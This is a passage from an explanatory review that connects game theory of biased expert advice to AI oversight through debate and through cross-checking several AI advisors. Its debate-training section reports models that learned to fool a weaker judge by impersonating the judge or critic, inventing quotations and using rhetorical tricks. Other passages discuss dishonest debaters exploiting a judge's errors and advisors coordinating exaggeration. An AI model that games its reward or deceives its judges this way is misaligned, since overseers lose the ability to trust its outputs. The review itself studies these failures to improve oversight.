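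The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about the effect of adding an expert. Earlier studies of similar games with one expert found significantly more honesty than theory predicts, and Bayindir and colleagues conclude that a second expert makes this excess insignificant. But they didn't run a one-expert condition themselves, so differences in participants or payoffs between the studies could also explain the result.

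### One expert and several listeners

As the previous section described, a public audience can make an expert more honest or less honest. Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested this with 48 Princeton students in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. The expert saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a message naming one of them. Each listener then chose between two actions. Participants played 18 rounds with one listener and 20 rounds in which two listeners heard the same message.

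The table shows how often the expert told the truth to each listener alone and to both in public.

| The expert's interests | First listener alone | Second listener alone | Both in public | Equilibrium in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with both | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned with the first, opposed to the second, more at stake with the first | 96% | 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Aligned with the first, opposed to the second, more at stake with the second | 97% | 72% | 80% | 50% |
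| Always wants one action from the first and the other action from the second | 43% | 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Opposed to both | 72% | 63% | 56% | 50% |

In the fourth row, a case of mutual discipline, the expert was nearly always honest in public. In the third row, a case of subversion, he was less honest in public than with the first listener alone, though he still told the truth more often than predicted.

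Most of the listeners adjusted too, but the second listener in the second row mistakenly distrusted the expert in public. The expert earned 25 points if the first listener chose correctly and 15 if the second chose wrongly, so he had more to gain from being honest in public. The second listener believed him only 17 per cent of the time, down from 56 per cent in private. With two options, disbelieving the expert means doing the opposite of what his message implies. By a rough calculation, these listeners were right only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had tossed a coin.

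The listeners seem to have considered only their own conflict with the expert and overlooked the other listener, whose presence gave the expert a reason to tell the truth. Like the participants who ignored the other circle, they responded sensibly to their immediate incentives but missed what another part of the game implied. Unlike the participants in the circle experiment, Battaglini and Makarov's listeners improved with experience, most quickly in the games where they had made the most mistakes.

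Listeners may also understand a message without benefiting from it. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016) reports an experiment in which an established firm knows the size of a market and has a reason to understate it to two firms that might enter. The established firm's messages were more truthful than theory predicts, and the other two firms recognised this. They still earned no more than they could have without any communication, because they didn't use the information well when deciding whether to enter.

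### Experts' mistakes and decision-makers' mistakes

When the experts' biases are known, decision-makers seem to cause more of the failure than experts do. In the circle experiment, decision-makers account for slightly more than half of the loss in both harder versions. In Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, the expert's honesty changed in the predicted direction every time, and the largest error was a listener's. When the biases are private, as in Minozzi and Woon's 2016 experiment, the experts' growing exaggeration seems to be the main problem.

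The division is less clear than these comparisons suggest, because experts and decision-makers respond to each other. In the games with four states, many experts lied in their awkward states, but they lost almost nothing because decision-makers so often failed to respond as the equilibrium requires. Decision-makers had reason to be unsure how to interpret a recommendation that might be self-serving. Limiting each expert to one question changed both sides' behaviour at once.

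Failing to punish disagreement also differs from ignoring useful evidence. A decision-maker who ignores the second circle makes a mistake she would benefit from correcting. One who refuses to contradict both experts is doing what is best for her once they have disagreed, and the problem is that the equilibrium depends on her doing something else. Teaching her more game theory might stop her from ignoring evidence, but it would probably not lead her to punish disagreement.

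## Debate between AI systems as a way to oversee them

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding the answers that a judge, either a person or another AI system, prefers. This works badly when the judge can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose training two AI systems to argue before a weaker judge and rewarding whichever one the judge declares the winner.

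The debaters first state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday, and debater A says Alaska while debater B says Bali. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether B's last statement answers A's objection, instead of comparing every destination. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

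The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any given setting.

### What a limited judge could settle

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting prime numbers. Suppose A claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but she can't count all the primes herself. A has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and B picks out a half with a wrong figure. A then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, only one number is left, and the judge can test it and see that A's claim about it is false. If A had said 172 and given correct figures throughout, B would have had no winning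 reply.

In general, A should win if A has a first statement such that, whatever B replies, A has a next statement, and so on until the judge says yes. In symbols,

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where q is the question, the x's are the statements and H is the judge's verdict. With a single statement, these are the problems whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. The theorem assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge need inspect only a tiny part of the transcript, which grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

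The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance. These results don't show how much the opposition contributed, because a single program might also choose better pixels than chance. A follow-up, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, therefore also compares debate with a single adviser.

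### How debate differs from expert advice

| | Expert advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties want | an action some distance from the best one | to win |
| What the judge can check | nothing | some claims |
| Whether she can commit to a rule | usually not | yes, developers can fix the judge's instructions before training |
| Who knows whose bias | usually everyone knows every bias | everyone knows what the training rewards |

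Debaters have no reason to collude because one's gain is the other's loss, whereas like-minded experts can agree to exaggerate together. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the debaters could then agree on consistent lies.

The last row depends on training working as intended. A developer knows what the reward is, but a trained model may have learned to pursue something else.

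### When the judge can check nothing

Suppose two debaters, A and B, can see a coin and the judge can't. A must argue for heads and B for tails. Let w(m₁, m₂) be the probability that the judge decides for A after A says m₁ and B says m₂. A's payoff is w and B's is 1 − w. Neither payoff depends on how the coin landed, and each debater can say the same things in either case, so they play the same zero-sum game whether the coin shows heads or tails.

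By the minimax theorem, a game like this with finitely many messages has a value, v. A has a way of arguing that wins with probability at least v whatever B says, and B has one that holds A to v at most. Both remain available however the coin landed, so under optimal play

P(A wins | heads) = P(A wins | tails) = v.

The verdict is unrelated to the coin, and the judge learns nothing that could improve it. If she initially gives heads a probability of 0.7, she is right with probability 0.7v + 0.3(1 − v), where v is the probability that her verdict is heads. That is at most 0.7, which she could achieve by ignoring the debate.

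Longer debates don't help, because m₁ and m₂ can each stand for a plan for a whole conversation. Letting the judge commit to a rule doesn't help either, because the argument holds for every rule w. Commitment does help with many of the biased experts in earlier sections, because their preferences depend on the state, but a debater who only wants to win is more like Krishna and Morgan's extremists.

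If both debaters are allowed to give the same answer, honesty is possible, but only because they are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. They would also be indifferent if the judge picked the winner at random.

### What checking adds

Irving and colleagues use the same coin to illustrate that nobody can usefully debate a fact that always stays hidden. If either debater can uncover the coin, A can prove heads when the coin shows heads but not when it shows tails. The debaters then play a different game in each case, and A wins only when the coin shows heads. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, formally defines a separate zero-sum game for each question, so A's chance of winning can depend on the right answer.

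In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modeled verifiable evidence, which interested parties can hide but can't falsify. If two informed parties want opposite things, any fact that would correct the judge's mistake helps one of them, and that party will disclose it.

When the judge can check only a little, debate helps by showing her where to look. If A had wrongly marked one of the 1,024 numbers as prime, B would lead her to the mistake, whereas testing one number at random would give her only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

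Some claims fall between cheap talk and hard evidence because a party can falsify them, but only at a cost. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studies two senders who want opposite decisions and for whom bigger lies cost more. In some equilibria, the decision-maker always chooses correctly, but these need implausible beliefs. In the equilibria that Vaccari finds plausible, both senders tell the truth when the right choice is clear-cut, and each sometimes lies when it is close. Shin had shown in 1998 that if evidence is fully verifiable, a court always does better by hearing two opposed parties than by conducting its own inquiry. Vaccari shows that the court's own inquiry can be better when evidence isn't fully verifiable.

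Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, ask when a decision-maker benefits from adding a second, opposed sender. If the second sender has enough to lose by lying, he restrains the first and adds little distortion of his own. But a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can get almost the whole truth from one sender, and adding a second may then make her worse off.

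Adding an opposed sender can leave the decision-maker worse off even when nobody can lie. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, senders with different evidence decide whether to show it. If showing evidence is costly, each sender shows less when the other shows more, because he expects the other's evidence to correct some of the bad impression his silence creates. Finding and explaining a flaw also takes effort in an AI debate, so a developer can't assume that a second debater will always bring out more evidence.

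### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and let A claim that x is prime. A divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. B can run a quick test that shows x isn't prime, so B knows that one of the ten claims is false. But finding the factor may be too hard for both debaters, in which case B can't say which claim is false. Beth Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

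Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in the 2023 paper, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, whereas under the 2018 theory it could need an exponential amount. But the debaters can no longer save effort by expanding only the part they disagree about.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that saving but no longer require B to find the flaw:

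1. A breaks the question into smaller claims.
2. B gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. A picks one claim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

A gains if it is right about the direction of B's error and loses if it is wrong. In the example, B says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Suppose A picks one and says that B's probability is too low. Roughly speaking, A gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since A can't tell which claim is false either, its expected gain is

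0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

This rule puts honest arguments that depend on every step at a disadvantage. If x were prime, B could still say that each claim was 90 per cent likely and that one of them was false. B would be off by only 0.1 on each claim, so A would gain little by correcting it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε for some small ρ. An argument that needs all ten claims to be true has a ρ of 10. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

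If A has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. If A can find a stable argument and answer all its parts, then in equilibrium A gives the right answer to almost every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in July 2026 after finding an error in the original theorem.

Models may not learn to play this equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages, and the models learned degenerate strategies instead of honest ones. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But their models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

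### Whether debate helps the judge

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains on tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

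Some of debate's early advantage over consultancy came from how the experiments were designed. Experimenters often had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters were trained to win.

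Two more recent studies measured what judges believed before and after the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a mistaken view of the topic.

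| Judges and topic | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.8% → 90.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3% → 78.9% | |

Debate helped people in both studies, but consultancy didn't. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. These two AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

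Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of when debate helps AI judges. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.)

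Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge mostly relied on the critic's opinion and checked less than it did without a critic. This fits the argument that in a zero-sum debate, a debater's statements are useful only if the judge can test them, but the explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in this study, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with fewer turns.

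### Training with debate

It is easier to help a judge when the arguments are fixed than when the debaters are learning the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge accepted the solution less often.

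Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed near the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more in practice than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

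The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself, the critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often accepted them. With this weaker judge, letting the first debater reply helped, bringing accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar study by Wells and colleagues in 2026 found that accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticisms.

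The experiment also gives some evidence that the reward determines what debaters try to do. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. Models instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore those instructions and solve the problems. This was a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because bad behaviour acquired in training may be harder to unlearn than behaviour that comes from instructions.

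### Persuasive falsehoods

A false argument may win because it is better presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it accused the right suspect. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

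Defenders of debate can reply that the opponent in this experiment had no chance to respond to the trick, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches. In the 2018 proposal, an opponent could win by pointing out the manipulation. The researchers also kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than that of a typical manipulation, though a debater in training would also keep whatever worked on its judge. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to unanswered rhetoric, but a test in which both sides can adapt would be more informative about debate.

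### Judges who make mistakes

A more basic weakness of the formal results is that they treat a person's answers to the final, simple questions as correct by definition, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. If people make systematic mistakes on those questions, debaters who play optimally will exploit them. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might just believe what they already thought. They suggested training judges, giving more weight to the better ones or taking a majority vote. They also hoped that debaters could win by admitting that a question was too hard and showing why.

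Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges. With weighted voting, human panels improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent correct, compared with 41.3 to 57.6 for individuals. No voting or discussion rule significantly improved panels of AI judges, even larger ones.

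Discussion among similar AI judges could favour the wrong answer. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

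## Cross-checking several AI advisors

A person with a medical or legal question can put it to several AI models within a minute and compare the answers. Unlike the debaters in the previous section, these models usually come from different companies, and nobody has trained them to attack one another. The benefit to the user depends on how the models' biases differ, how much she knows about those biases, and how often the models make the same mistakes.

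### Competition between misaligned models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines when several misaligned models can serve a user as well as one model whose goals exactly match hers. One of its examples is a doctor who consults models funded by drug companies.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each patient needs one of them. The doctor scores 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 otherwise. The company behind model A gets the same score, plus 0.6 whenever she prescribes drug A. The company behind model B gets the same score, plus 0.6 whenever she prescribes drug B. Neither company wants quite what she wants, but because she always prescribes one of the two drugs, the average of the companies' scores is always her score plus 0.3.

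Collina and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let u be the user's utility and U₁, …, U_k the utilities of the companies, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights w₁, …, w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Apart from the constant, the user's utility is then within ε of the convex hull of the companies' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the example, ε is zero.

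First, each company fixes how its model will respond in any conversation. The user learns these rules, for instance by testing the models, and then decides how to question them and which action to take. The first theorem also assumes that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action. Then, in every equilibrium, her expected utility is within 2ε of what she would get from such a model.

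To see why, suppose the doctor prescribes correctly only 80 per cent of the time. The companies' expected scores then add up to 2 × 0.8 + 0.6, or 2.2. If either company switched to a fully honest model, she would always prescribe correctly, and the scores would add up to 2.6. At least one company would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. The same argument holds if the companies gain 6 from a sale instead of 0.6.

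Most of the positive results in earlier sections show only that a good equilibrium exists. This result holds in every equilibrium because the companies can commit. Commitment rules out babbling, since a company that deploys an honest model can count on the user to notice. Collina and colleagues think commitment suits current models, because developers fix a model's weights before releasing it. They add that cheap talk may become the better description as AI agents change more over time.

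The second theorem weakens the assumption about a perfectly aligned model, which now only has to help the user estimate roughly how good each action is. But she must report her beliefs honestly throughout the conversation and choose her actions partly at random, favouring better ones. The theorem also requires her information and the models' information to overlap in a certain sense. Its guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With two possible actions and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the paper's formulas give about 120 trillion rounds to guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.1. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case.

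In the third theorem, the user tests all the models in advance and then uses only the best one, as an employer might when signing a contract. She again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, without any assumption about how much she could learn from such a model. If the best model fell short by more than 2ε, some company would gain by offering a better one.

All three results depend on the companies responding to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the two lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. But suppose each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones innocent, which makes the claim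 just credible enough for the judge to acquit. The judge reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, no more often than if she had convicted everyone.

### How well the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by asking GPT-4.1 mini to score 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt represented the user, and 100 rewordings of it represented imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted combination of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single version. When they used people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent, depending on how they restricted the weights. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single version.

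They also compared nine language models with people who had answered opinion surveys. The best weighted combination again matched a person's answers better than any single model.

These tests support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than its parts, but they check a weaker condition than the theorems require. They measure average error, while the theorems' ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The first two tests also used a single model with different prompts, and rival companies' models might differ in other ways.

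A final set of simulations computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one model. The user did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases adding a second AI significantly raised her worst equilibrium outcome. The simulations used small tables of utilities, so they don't show how deployed models or their developers behave.

The condition could also hold by chance. If every developer tries to give its model the user's utility and errs at random, the errors tend to cancel out. By the paper's formula, with ten actions and ten states, 415 models are enough for an ε of 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. But the errors have to be independent, because adding more models doesn't remove an error they all share.

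*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the condition to many users with different preferences. One version allows for companies that care about how many users take a particular action, such as buying a product.

### Biases that cancel out

This condition is very different from Battaglini's requirement that two experts' biases not be parallel. With squared losses, an expert with bias b loses

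|y − θ − b|² = |y − θ|² − 2b·(y − θ) + |b|².

The first term is the decision-maker's own loss and the last is a constant. A weighted average of the experts' losses therefore matches hers if the middle terms cancel, which requires

w₁b₁ + … + w_kb_k = 0.

The biases therefore have to surround zero. Two biases can cancel only if they point in exactly opposite directions, which makes them parallel. Battaglini's two questions don't work with parallel biases, so no pair of biased experts can meet both conditions.

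The experts in the schools and hospitals example, with biases of (3, 1) and (1, 2), meet Battaglini's condition, but they fail the new one because both want to spend more on both budgets. Adding a third expert with a bias of (−4, −3) would make the biases cancel. If every AI model on the market leans the same way on some question, for instance towards recommending more use of AI, no weighting can remove that lean. Battaglini's method could in principle still work if the models' biases also differ in some other respect.

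### When two biases are nearly parallel

A short calculation shows how much errors in the reports matter to Battaglini's method when the biases are nearly parallel. Let d₁ and d₂ be arrows of length 1 in the directions of the two biases, with an angle φ between them. The user asks expert 2 for d₁·θ and expert 1 for d₂·θ. Suppose the first answer is too high by ε and the second too low by ε, where ε is now an error in a report. The error e in her action then satisfies

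d₁·e = ε and d₂·e = −ε.

Adding the equations shows that e has no component along the line halfway between the two biases. Subtracting them shows that its length is

ε / sin(φ/2).

| Angle between the biases | Error in the action |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4ε |
| 60° | 2ε |
| 30° | 3.9ε |
| 6° | 19ε |
| 1° | 115ε |

Suppose two AI advisors both want to spend more on schools and hospitals in nearly equal amounts, and their biases differ by 6 degrees. If their reports are each off by £1 million in opposite directions, the user will give one budget about £13.5 million too much and the other about £13.5 million too little. If both reports are £1 million too high, the total error is about £1 million. With independent random errors, the typical error in the action is about 13.5 times the typical error in a report.

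This calculation holds the experts' behaviour fixed. Experts who knew their reports were noisy might answer differently, and a user who expected errors would give less weight to implausible combinations of answers.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, which is easier than measuring the directions of their biases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 per cent on the other. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33 and 13 per cent of the time.

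More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and co-authors also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Part of this pattern may arise because accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, some of which have one especially tempting wrong answer.

Later studies found similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, and described the three models as "a single oracle with noise". That description slightly overstates their similarity, since some events surprise every forecaster and push all their errors in the same direction.

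*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but a user has no easy way to tell which one.

Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often every model fails on the same question, since no vote among the models can then produce the right answer. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed together on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on just 17 such problems. In a smaller pool, Chen trained software to pick the best model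 for each question, but it did not reliably outperform always using the best single model.

However, strong models don't always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models by how far their responses deviated on 62 tasks. The weaker models' deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. A user may therefore do better to measure the overlap on her own kind of question than to assume it.

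Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept 4 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it more, from 9.8 to 6.8 per cent.

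Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using probes that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

Agreement between models is still evidence that a claim is true, but it is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each model accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. A claim that one model accepts is false 18 per cent of the time. If two models accept it and their errors are independent, it is false 5 per cent of the time. This rises to 10 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.36 on both true and false claims.

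A user can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, this check can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

### Advisors who may be dishonest

The earlier results on biases of uncertain size and direction still assume that the decision-maker knows roughly which way each expert leans. She may not know whether an AI model is biased at all. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* shows that when experts are either honest or want the highest possible action, having more of them available can make the decision-maker worse off.

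Suppose a product is equally likely to be bad, average or good, worth −1, 0 or 1. Each AI model observes the quality and is honest with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is a promoter, whose objective is to maximize the user's estimate. If only one model is available, an honest one reports the exact quality and a promoter always reports "good".

Now suppose the user can ask a second model at almost no cost. She will ask it whenever the first answer is "good", because the second model may expose a promoter. A promoter with a bad product then does better to answer "average", which she would believe without checking, so "average" is no longer credible. In the equilibrium that Thordal-Le Quement describes, an honest model can reveal only whether the product is bad.

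| How the user asks | What an honest model reveals | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with no second available | the exact quality | 0.142 |
| One model, then another if the first doesn't say "bad" | only whether the product is bad | 0.174 |
| Both models at once | the exact quality | 0.016 |

When she asks both experts at once, a promoter can't discourage her from seeking a second opinion. The figure in the last row is based on her believing the less favourable answer if they differ, which is reasonable because only promoters lie and they never understate. Asking several AI models at once is cheap, so users can often avoid being discouraged in this way. Thordal-Le Quement finds that asking experts one at a time can be better when consultations are expensive and experts are only moderately trustworthy.

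In *Fake Experts*, Lahr and Winkelmann (2019) study a decision-maker who hears from honest advisors, whose evidence varies in quality, and from partisans, who always push for yes or always push for no. The partisans copy whichever honest advisors sound most certain, so she has to limit how much weight she gives to confidence.

For example, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. An honest advisor is 95 per cent sure of his answer one time in five and 60 per cent sure otherwise, while a partisan always gives his side's answer and claims to be 95 per cent sure. If a tenth of advisors are partisans for yes and another tenth for no, an answer given with 95 per cent confidence is right only 70 per cent of the time. Once partisans make up about 21 per cent on each side, confident answers are no more reliable than hesitant ones, and the person consulting the advisors can do no better than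 count votes. If she knew who the partisans were, she could ignore them and still benefit from the best-informed honest advisors. A model's stated confidence is therefore of little use to someone who can't rule out models that overstate it.

### When adding an advisor costs an honest one

An advisor with a known, moderate bias may also become less honest when the decision-maker consults someone else. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) models a leader who has some evidence of her own and can consult one or both of two advisors. One is close to her politically, and the other is more biased but better informed.

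Suppose each of the three has one yes-or-no signal, like the doctors with one patient each, and the closer advisor's signal is almost as good as the other's. If the closer advisor's bias is 0.05, the leader should choose as follows:

| Bias of the better-informed advisor | Whom she should consult | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 0.10 | both | about 0.033 |
| about 0.10 to 0.125 | only the better-informed advisor | 0.042 |
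| above 0.125 | only the closer advisor | about 0.042 |

As the better-informed advisor becomes more biased, the leader first dismisses his colleague. As with the doctors, an advisor is harder to keep honest when she also hears another honest report, so the better-informed advisor is now honest only if she listens to him alone. If his bias grows further, he won't be honest even as her only advisor, and she brings the colleague back.

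Park and Squintani also consider a leader who isn't sure how biased the better-informed advisor is. If she learns that he is more likely to share her views than she thought, she may add the closer advisor as well. They note that the results could change if advisors cared about a reputation for honesty, because the leader could then check their reports against each other. AI companies probably care about this, at least on questions where users can later find out the answer.

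### Whether language models fit these theories

Most of these theories assume that an expert's bias is fixed. Tests by Collina and colleagues suggest that a language model's preferences are less stable, since rewording the instructions to a single model produced a useful variety of judgements. Other biases may be more stable. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges rated less accurate models too highly, especially those from the same company. These inflated ratings came from shared errors, so they don't show that the judges were trying to favour anyone.

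There is some evidence that language models respond to rivals. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language-model agents running firms in simulated markets competed more aggressively on price when they could see more of their competitors' prices. The critics in the debate experiments also learned to attack correct solutions when this earned them more reward. But setting prices and winning debates are different from advising a user. Gorbett and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Josef Chen compared answers that models gave separately, so their results don't show whether a model would change its advice if it knew the user was also consulting another.

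The strategic players may be the companies instead of the models. Collina and colleagues mostly describe the game this way, but they don't test whether companies choose their models' behaviour in response to the answers rival models give users. A company can study its rivals' products before training its next model. If companies ignore those answers when they train, users are in the position of the judge whose two lawyers ignored each other.

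None of these studies tests whether models from different companies can coordinate their advice. Two copies of the same model, both biased toward a high action, might defeat the lower-report rule without any contact because they exaggerate in the same way when asked the same question.
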